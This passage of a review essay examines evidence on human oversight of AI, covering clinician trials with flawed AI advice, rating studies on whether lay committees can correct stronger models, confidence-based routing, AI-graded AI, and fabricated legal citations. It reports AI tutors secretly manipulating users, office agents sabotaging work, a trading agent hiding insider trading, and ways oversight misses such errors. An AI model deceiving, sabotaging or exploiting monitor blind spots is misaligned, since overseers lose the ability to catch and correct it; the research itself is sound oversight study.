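Jabbour and colleagues (2023) also showed some clinicians evidence that the AI was defective. In their JAMA trial, 457 clinicians used AI models to help diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. Some of the models were systematically biased. Half of the clinicians saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

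The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions reduced this to 61.7%, or to 63.9% when shown with the explanations. The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be a failsafe against flawed AI.

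The result is discouraging, but a highlighted patch on an X-ray is harder to interpret than a written warning that the model is using the wrong part of the image. The clinician has to know what the highlighting means, notice that it is in the wrong place and conclude that the prediction is unreliable. Few clinicians have practice at this. The flaw was visible, but it may not have been human-legible in the time they had. The experiment used written cases, and Rohan Khera and colleagues argued in an accompanying editorial that time pressure in real clinics would probably make such errors worse.

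### Unsafe doses in intensive care

The best evidence on clinicians comes from a simulated intensive-care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 doctors treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ward had a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors examined each patient and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the doses an AI recommended and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give them automatically.

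The researchers had written all six recommendations, two of which were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little treatment. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

Festor and colleagues' headline figure of 92% includes doctors who let an unsafe recommendation through but asked for a senior opinion. Doctors had asked for a second opinion 40% of the time before seeing any AI advice, so some of these requests probably had nothing to do with noticing an error. That would make 92% too high as a measure of how often doctors noticed errors, although a senior colleague might still have stopped the dose.

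The doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, so the earlier break-even condition would be met only if more than about 26% of recommendations were unsafe. In the experiment, 33% were. If only 5% were unsafe, the doctors would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 275 safe ones in every 1,000. But the condition assumes that rejecting a safe recommendation does as much harm as accepting an unsafe one, and here it usually wouldn't. Nobody knows the ideal dose for a particular patient with sepsis, and a doctor who stops a safe recommendation will normally give a different reasonable dose. As in Go, a needless precaution does little harm.

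Several things made the errors easy to catch. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, doctors in a pilot test agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The participants were under no time pressure, knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients, and had already chosen a dose to compare with the recommendation. They looked longer at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but not at its explanations or at the patient's chart, so an extreme dose probably looked wrong to them without further checking.

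Most of them also kept to their decisions under social pressure. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used the weaknesses of an actual AI system instead of inventing errors. They compared its recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients with sepsis had received. The system improved on the doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to make six complex decisions with its advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8%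 of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

The AI is better on average, and people correct it where it is weak, as useful overseers of a stronger system would. The researchers think the poor advice prompted physicians to reconsider their assessments. But the comparison is with always following the AI's advice, which is an easy standard to beat, and it doesn't show whether physicians would have chosen even better with no advice.

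### When doctors don't use good advice

A doctor can also fail by rejecting correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

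A physician who had copied GPT-4's best answers would have done far better than physicians who combined its answers with their own judgement. One possible reason is that physicians settled on a first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't measure how often this happened. Another is that physicians may have received worse answers, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers carefully refined the one they used to get GPT-4's 92% score. That score also comes from only three attempts at six cases, and the 95% interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 points.

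Physicians were more willing to change their minds in another experiment. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. They answered four questions, consulting GPT-4 after each answer and revising if they wished. At first, only 12% chose the right answer to the first question, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Accuracy across the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. The experiment used one case and no deliberately wrong advice, so it shows that physicians will change an answer, but not that they do so only when they should.

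Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after being told it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The same doctor can be prone to both algorithm aversion and automation bias. The radiologists reading knee scans in the earlier analysis by Campagner and colleagues nearly always kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Telling doctors to trust AI less would prevent some errors and cause others.

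### Why people accept a wrong answer

**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu says that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and that physicians deferred especially strongly when its explanation came first. The eye-tracking results suggest that advice can affect people before they start weighing it. The screening readers looked less at the cases where the AI had failed to mark a cancer, so they had less evidence for disagreeing with it.

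Liu and colleagues report that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has clearly helped in some medical tasks and not in others. During a colonoscopy, software can flag a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor only has to look at it. In a trial with 685 patients, such software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a written diagnosis, however, takes about as much thought as making one. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis because no trial has varied the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same.

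A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though explanations ought to reduce the harm from wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanation formats on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The errors were GPT-4's own rather than inserted by the researchers.

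| Format | GPT-4's first choice correct | Radiologists gave the same answer when it was right | Radiologists gave the same answer when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

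The list did worst, which is surprising because doctors list possible diagnoses themselves to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures don't support this very well. Radiologists gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% of the time with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making GPT-4 more accurate and its correct answers more persuasive. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 also made only four to seven errors per format, and they weren't all on the same cases, so radiologists may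 have done badly with the list partly because its errors were more tempting.

Other evidence that explanations help is also weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the areas the predictions were based on raised it to 88.5%, not significantly higher than with predictions alone.

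People also learn to trust a system that is usually right. Dratsch and colleagues built this trust with ten correct suggestions, and a good system in a hospital would build far more. Such trust is often reasonable. If a system makes one mistake in 100 cases and a proper check takes two minutes, a doctor has to spend more than three hours checking per mistake. It is hard to stay careful when checks so rarely find a mistake.

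Clinicians may follow wrong AI advice without being especially inclined to trust machines. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become worse at noticing when it is wrong. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this in four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

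Sánchez, who regards the study as an early signal, points out that nothing was randomised. The mix of patients may have changed, or the season may have mattered. The choice of which patients got AI could also have produced the fall by itself. If doctors started using the software for the patients most likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have fewer to find. The effect remained after statistical adjustment for differences between the procedures, but adjustment can only correct for differences that the researchers recorded. The study also doesn't show whether doctors lost skill or made less effort. A doctor who is used to software that flags growths may look less carefully without it, and might recover quickly.

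If the effect is real, it matters for every trial in this field, because most of the participants learned medicine without AI and may catch more of its mistakes than doctors who have worked with it for a decade. Liu and colleagues also warn of "never-skilling", in which trainees use AI so early that they never acquire the skill. The early-stage residents who accepted wrong risk estimates hadn't lost any skill, but their results show how well someone without it oversees AI.

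### Which countermeasures have worked?

One trial has produced a clear improvement. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. Three language models from different families supplied the scores. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

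The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the lights. The errors were also unusually easy for the lights to flag, because the researchers had planted them and the three other models were unlikely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may well make it too. The light would then be green, and a physician who has learned to rely on the lights might be even less likely to object.

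Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In the simplest version, people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Xu's finding about the order of presentation supports this approach. The intensive-care experiment supports it more weakly. Every doctor chose a dose before seeing the AI's advice, and doctors did not follow most of the unsafe advice, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order contributed.

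Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but did little when they came later. Suppose judging first leads doctors to reject an extra 20% of wrong advice and an extra 2% of right advice. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, they will catch 10 more errors in every 1,000 cases and reject 19 more correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to follow a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In the chest-pain trial, however, physicians answered first and still improved a great deal after seeing GPT-4's answers.

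Giving doctors more room to reason for themselves may not help. Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time when they saw less prescriptive advice, compared with 56.3% when they saw simple recommendations. A clear recommendation may be easier to disagree with. Researchers have tested a related idea, showing evidence without a verdict, on people who rate AI answers.

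### Planted errors and real ones

The main limitation of these trials is that the errors are far too common. The advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammogram experiment, a third of those in the intensive care experiment, and half of those that Qazi and colleagues gave to the physicians who received flawed advice. Errors this frequent may keep people unusually alert, so catch rates in practice could be lower. But participants also know that no patient will suffer, so they may take less care than they would at work.

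Planted errors may also be easier or harder to see than real ones. A wildly excessive dose is easier to notice than most mistakes a good system would make, while a slightly wrong rating that a researcher has designed to look plausible may be harder. Real AI mistakes also tend to occur on difficult or ambiguous cases, where clinicians are more likely to be wrong too, whereas a researcher can attach wrong advice to a case that any clinician would get right alone. Planted errors can therefore create more opportunity, in the sense used earlier, than a real system would leave, and a trial that uses them may overstate how well clinicians would oversee such a system.

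Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of heart traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. That acceptance rate is lower than most of the experiments would suggest. Trained clinicians can read the trace directly, so the error was probably fairly easy to see.

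A trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist appointments also found no sign that doctors copied its assessments wholesale. According to *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who hadn't. This is reassuring about routine use, but it doesn't show what those doctors would do with a wrong assessment.

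Some failures can't be detected from any single case. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis-warning model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a system's accuracy across a population. However attentive its doctors are, a hospital has to count errors to find a problem like this.

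### Is medicine unusual?

Medicine seems to follow the general pattern. The meta-analysis of 106 studies mentioned earlier, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), covered many kinds of work and found that combining people and AI produced gains where people were better and losses where the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involve making a decision, as diagnosis does. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

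AI can still help doctors. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readings, and screen-reading work fell by 44%. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

Averages can also hide the cases where people are most useful. The sepsis system that Sivaraman and colleagues studied was better than doctors overall, so the pattern in the meta-analysis suggests that human review would be harmful. But physicians improved considerably on its advice in complex cases. If a hospital could recognise those cases in advance, letting doctors overrule the system only in them might keep most of the benefit of human review and avoid many needless objections.

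## Rating experiments: can ordinary people correct a stronger model?

The clinicians in those trials had years of training, but much of the human judgement used to build and test AI models comes from people without such training, who rate outputs for an hourly wage. Three studies measured how well such people correct a model. All three recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers recorded people's answers alone, the AI's answers alone and the right answers, so they could test rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. Rishub Jain led or co-led all three studies, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

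### Checking facts

In the fact-checking experiment mentioned at the start, Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The 475 raters in the first round had only a short tutorial but could search the web.

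The AI was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote and doesn't explain the difference.)

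The researchers then used the raters' majority verdict for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's verdict for the rest. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, with about 30 more sentences judged correctly, so the AI and the raters together did better than either alone. But the researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

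The rule also left the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. Judging from the figures, these were roughly 125 of the about 236 sentences the AI got wrong.

### Evidence without a verdict

Next, Jain and colleagues tried to make raters better at the sentences the AI was unsure about. They split raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work.

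| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other two figures in its row.

The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters without help got more of the sentences the AI got wrong right, which shows that the harm came from over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone made no significant difference, but adding reasoning or a confidence score made it harmful. Raters relied too much on the AI even though the screen warned them in several places that the information could be misleading, and a bonus doubled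 the hourly pay of anyone who was at least 80% accurate.

Quotations didn't cause the same problem, probably because they can be useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong. Suppose a sentence says that a bridge opened in 1932. The AI finds a page saying that builders finished the bridge in 1931 and that it opened the following year, but misreads it and calls the sentence inaccurate. A rater who sees the verdict and a fluent explanation may accept the mistake, but one who sees only the quotation has to work out what it means and will probably get it right.

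The choice of quotations seems to matter too. Raters who saw only the raw search results, or who saw the AI argue for both verdicts, did no better than raters who saw nothing.

The statistical evidence for quotations is fairly weak. The improvement over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the best of nine comparisons. If the nine were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this good about 19% of the time. The groups had supplied too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote to improve accuracy, so the researchers ran a follow-up in which 264 raters saw search results and quotations. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

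That is two points higher than the 89.3% from raters without help, but some raters in the follow-up had more practice than those in the first round, because it was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, after more practice, individual raters without help were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%, which is a bigger improvement than the quotations had produced. The combined system now reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, so the quotations added almost no benefit.

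Practised raters gained little from seeing the AI's selection of evidence, perhaps because they had learned to find good evidence themselves. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. But a wrong verdict could still mislead the people who remained, so help that is harmless or useful to beginners can evidently hold back people who have become good at the task. On the low-confidence sentences, raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less than the 74.1% for raters who saw none of it.

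### Harder questions and a smaller gain

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked whether the result would hold outside fact-checking. They collected questions about doctoral-level science, long stories, logic puzzles, facts that require a web search, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered the questions, and so did about 420 people, with at least three human answers per question. The researchers excluded one set of questions that the model nearly always got right, which left 1,586 for routing. They used 40% of these to set the routing rules and the remaining 952 to test the rules.

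The AI answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, while the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. Always using the majority answer instead of the AI's would have corrected the AI on only 8.9% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 28%. The best rules for choosing between the two answers reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions.

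The researchers sized the study to detect a gain like the first one in the fact-checking experiment, which was four times as large. If the true gain was 0.4 points, they had about a 5% chance of detecting it, hardly more than the chance of a false positive. The result is therefore compatible with no gain.

The rules sent at least 93% of the questions to the AI, and the results suggest this was the right choice. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time. Many of the questions that were hard for GPT-5-mini were also hard for people. In contrast, the fact-checkers had beaten their AI by 11 points on the sentences it was unsure about.

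Participants could also use AI tools to look for information, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. Some of the human answers may therefore have repeated an AI's mistakes, in which case people working without AI might have offered more than 8.9%.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individuals' accuracy on the 122 questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they accepted correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

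### Manipulation and fraud

The researchers then read the questions on which people and the AI disagreed. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor might secretly be trying to make the user click a suspicious link, run hidden code or find a researcher's email address. People caught social manipulation that GPT-5-mini missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards the email address. GPT-5-mini caught technical threats that people missed, such as a suspicious link disguised as a learning resource.

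In another set, an AI agent did office work and might also have been carrying out secret sabotage. Most people have a lifetime's experience of being lied to, and they recognised actions that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulating social media or emailing inappropriate content. The model was better at finding sabotage within routine operations, such as an allocation of the wrong amount. Finding that kind of sabotage requires comparing each action with the instructions, and few people have the patience to do this for a long list of transactions.

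On factual questions, all 12 cases in which only people were right required just one fact, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better when the answer required linking several facts.

These patterns are plausible but rest on few examples. Each of the two sets had about 60 test conversations, and the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the results. On the tutor conversations, people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one conversation.

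On the office transcripts, the majority verdict was right only 42.2% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The labels may partly explain this. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent's sabotage succeeded, so a rater who noticed a failed attempt was marked wrong. In one transcript from the same source, raters had apparently been too suspicious, but when Shi and colleagues later read it, they saw that the agent had sent out data as the AI assistant described.

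In a final variation, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about those it was unsure of. This helped with chains of factual searches, but it got all 17 deception questions in the test wrong. In one conversation, the tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model split this conversation into ten questions on topics like weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Even an overseer with excellent judgement can't catch a problem if the AI chooses what they look at and leaves the problem out.

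### Two nearly equal judges

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies in July and August 2026. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. At least three people answered each question without help, and at least three more answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. The researchers treated each group as a committee, took its most common answer, and compared the committees with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

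Many of the tasks resemble actual oversight, such as judging whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Without help, the committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse on 15.5%. Always choosing the better of the two answers would therefore have given 78.0% accuracy.

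The opportunity is larger than it would be in ordinary use because the researchers looked for tasks that models often fail. They rejected several otherwise suitable tests because models already did too well on them, including one on finding hidden backdoors in code, on which a model scored 95.8%. The committees were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. If the same share held for a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the opportunity would be only 1.8% of questions.

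Some of the opportunity is also luck, as in the earlier coin-flip example, because about half of the questions had only two possible answers.

But luck can't explain the results for the household robot. On one group of clearly specified tasks, people correctly refused 48 dangerous instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, and Sonnet refused only two that people would have carried out. People also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. The extra caution is probably worthwhile for a robot that could start a fire.

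People weren't always more suspicious than Sonnet. In another task, an AI trading agent received insider tips, bought shares, and explained the purchase to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest explanations deceptive when people judged them correctly, while people wrongly called only two deceptive when Sonnet judged them correctly. However, Sonnet also caught four deceptive explanations that people missed.

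### How help reduced the number of corrections

For one kind of help in this study, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers, with reasons. For the other, Gemini split the question into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Kind of help | Committee accuracy on the model's errors | Change on the model's correct answers | Committee accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
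| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Question in parts (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Committees with either kind of help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% for Sonnet and from 13.2% to about 8% for Gemini. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this and might conclude that the second kind of help was worth adopting. Both kinds of help also made people worse at recognising dangerous plans for the household robot. They judged 89.7% of the detailed ones correctly without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the question split into parts.

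Advice can lead people away from a sound judgement, as one example shows. A user asked an AI assistant which statement about eating disorders fitted the user's own demographic group. The assistant chose "statistically less likely", which presumes that the user is a man. When the user then asked for a definite answer about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked without help called this deceptive, each in less than a minute. Three other raters saw Sonnet's suggestions, which included an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of them accepted it. Shi and colleagues chose this example from the cases with the largest effects, so it isn't typical.

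Dividing up the questions often left raters with little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

The comparison can't prove that the help caused the drop. Different people took part in each condition, and the records don't show that the researchers assigned them at random. All the unassisted answers about the household robot came from only 11 people. On the questions that required a web search, the AI helping people couldn't search, but the models in the main comparison could.

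The researchers also found and corrected two of their own mistakes. On one dataset, they had given unassisted committees about seven votes per question and assisted ones about three, which made working without help look better. On another, their software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how the answers were formatted, which made one kind of help look better. Even so, the drop appears with both kinds of help and both models, and it fits the over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment.

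### The errors that routing missed

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. But when all the test questions were pooled, routing between Sonnet and unaided committees gained 0.9 points over Sonnet. Perfect routing would have gained about 12 points.

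The main difficulty was that when the AI was uncertain, people were more reliable than it on some tasks but not on others. The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated divided answers as a sign of uncertainty. When Sonnet's answers were divided and it disagreed with the human committee, the committee was right more often on cultural questions, by 33 cases to 17, but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles, by 17 to 11. A rule that sends every uncertain case to a person will therefore do well on cultural questions and badly on reasoning puzzles.

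Other errors came with no sign of uncertainty. On dangerous household instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right. Three of the routing methods each missed about 59% of the available human corrections in the robot and deception tasks, compared with 3–4% in the other tasks. Xu and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-5-mini's confidence on their deception questions was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. So routing by confidence worked worst on some of the tasks where common sense could have helped most.

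A router could use the question instead of the AI's confidence. Shi and colleagues instructed another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to send people the cases that might involve social manipulation, everyday fraud or a simple factual search, and to leave most others to the AI. They based these instructions on patterns that Xu and colleagues had found. This router gained about five points on a test of deceptive messages and lost about seven on cultural knowledge. On average it did slightly worse than the AI alone, so what people caught in the earlier study was a poor guide to what they would catch in new tasks.

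### Would a second AI do instead?

A second AI model costs far less than a committee of people and doesn't get tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. Someone who always chose the right answer when either source gave it would have reached 78.1–79.1% accuracy with a model and a human committee, but only 74.9% with the two models. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall.

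Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when one AI model grades another. Nine models marked other models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers also gave all the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to see how similar their answers were.

Measuring similarity takes care because two good models often agree just by both being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also counted two models as agreeing on a mistake only if they chose the same wrong answer, and accounted for the probability each model gave to every option.

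The AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right against 41%. A likely reason is that judges miss errors they would make themselves.

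Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a second AI will become a less independent check at the same time as errors become harder for people to see. However, the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers could train a checker to make different mistakes.

The lower correlation doesn't always make people the better second opinion. Some of it may come from random slips, which don't coincide with anyone's errors but don't help catch them either. A second opinion also has to be accurate enough, as the formula in the section on probability showed. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people and Gemini were about equally accurate, so the difference in correlation could determine which was the better second opinion. On the questions that Xu and colleagues used, people scored 19 points lower than GPT-5-mini, so a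 second model as good as the first might well have been more useful than a committee of people, even though its mistakes were more similar.

### Why the first study found a clearer gain

In all three studies, people were less accurate than the AI overall but were right in some cases where it was wrong, and the AI's suggestions helped mainly when they were correct. The studies differ in how much routing helped.

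| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% (Sonnet) |
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Opportunity | not reported | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Gain over the AI from routing, people without help | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points (all test questions together) |

The capability gap doesn't explain the difference. Routing gained less in the study by Shi and colleagues, where the gap was smallest, at less than three points, than in the fact-checking experiment, where it was about seven.

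The kind of task seems to matter more. A person who can search the web may find it easy to check a fact that the AI is unsure about, but careful thought may not be enough to solve a puzzle that the AI can't solve. The two later studies support this explanation, because routing also helped with their factual search questions. Xu and colleagues gained 1.6 points, the same as in the fact-checking experiment, though their gain was only three questions out of 180. Shi and colleagues raised Sonnet's accuracy on such questions from 81.2% to 86.2% with committees that scored 80.4% on their own. They gained almost nothing with Gemini, which was already right 89.2% of the time.

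The first study's test was also easier. Jain and colleagues chose one cut-off for one task and measured the gain on the same sentences they had used to choose it. In the later studies, researchers chose their rules using some questions and tested them on others, and Shi and colleagues applied each rule to very different tasks. Some of the first study's advantage may therefore come from a cut-off that suited its data unusually well.

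Neither of the later studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, showed people evidence without an answer. Both showed candidate answers or proposed answers to parts of the question, which are closer to the verdicts that had misled the fact-checkers than to the quotations that had helped them. Shi and colleagues call evidence without a verdict a promising starting point, but so far the support for it comes from one task and one AI model, and from raters who stopped benefiting once they had practised. This approach is also harder to apply outside fact-checking. An AI can quote a web page about a bridge, but a person has to read the conversation to judge whether a tutor is manipulating a student.

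## Reports from real use: obvious errors caught and missed

The raters in those studies saw one question at a time, and the researchers paid them to look for the right answer. At work, people often have a lot of AI output and other work to do. Reports from ordinary use are a poor guide to how well people judge AI output, but they can show who checked it, how late they did so, and what reason they had to check.

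### Invented citations

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent these decisions. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two, so invented decisions are among the easiest AI errors to check.

The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because, they said, their subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of rulings about such errors. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

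In Garner v. Kadince, a 2025 Utah appeal, an unlicensed law clerk got the petition's citations from ChatGPT, and Charlotin reports that neither lawyer on that side reviewed the petition before filing it. Their opponents showed that one of the cited cases existed only in ChatGPT's output. The penalty was $1,000.

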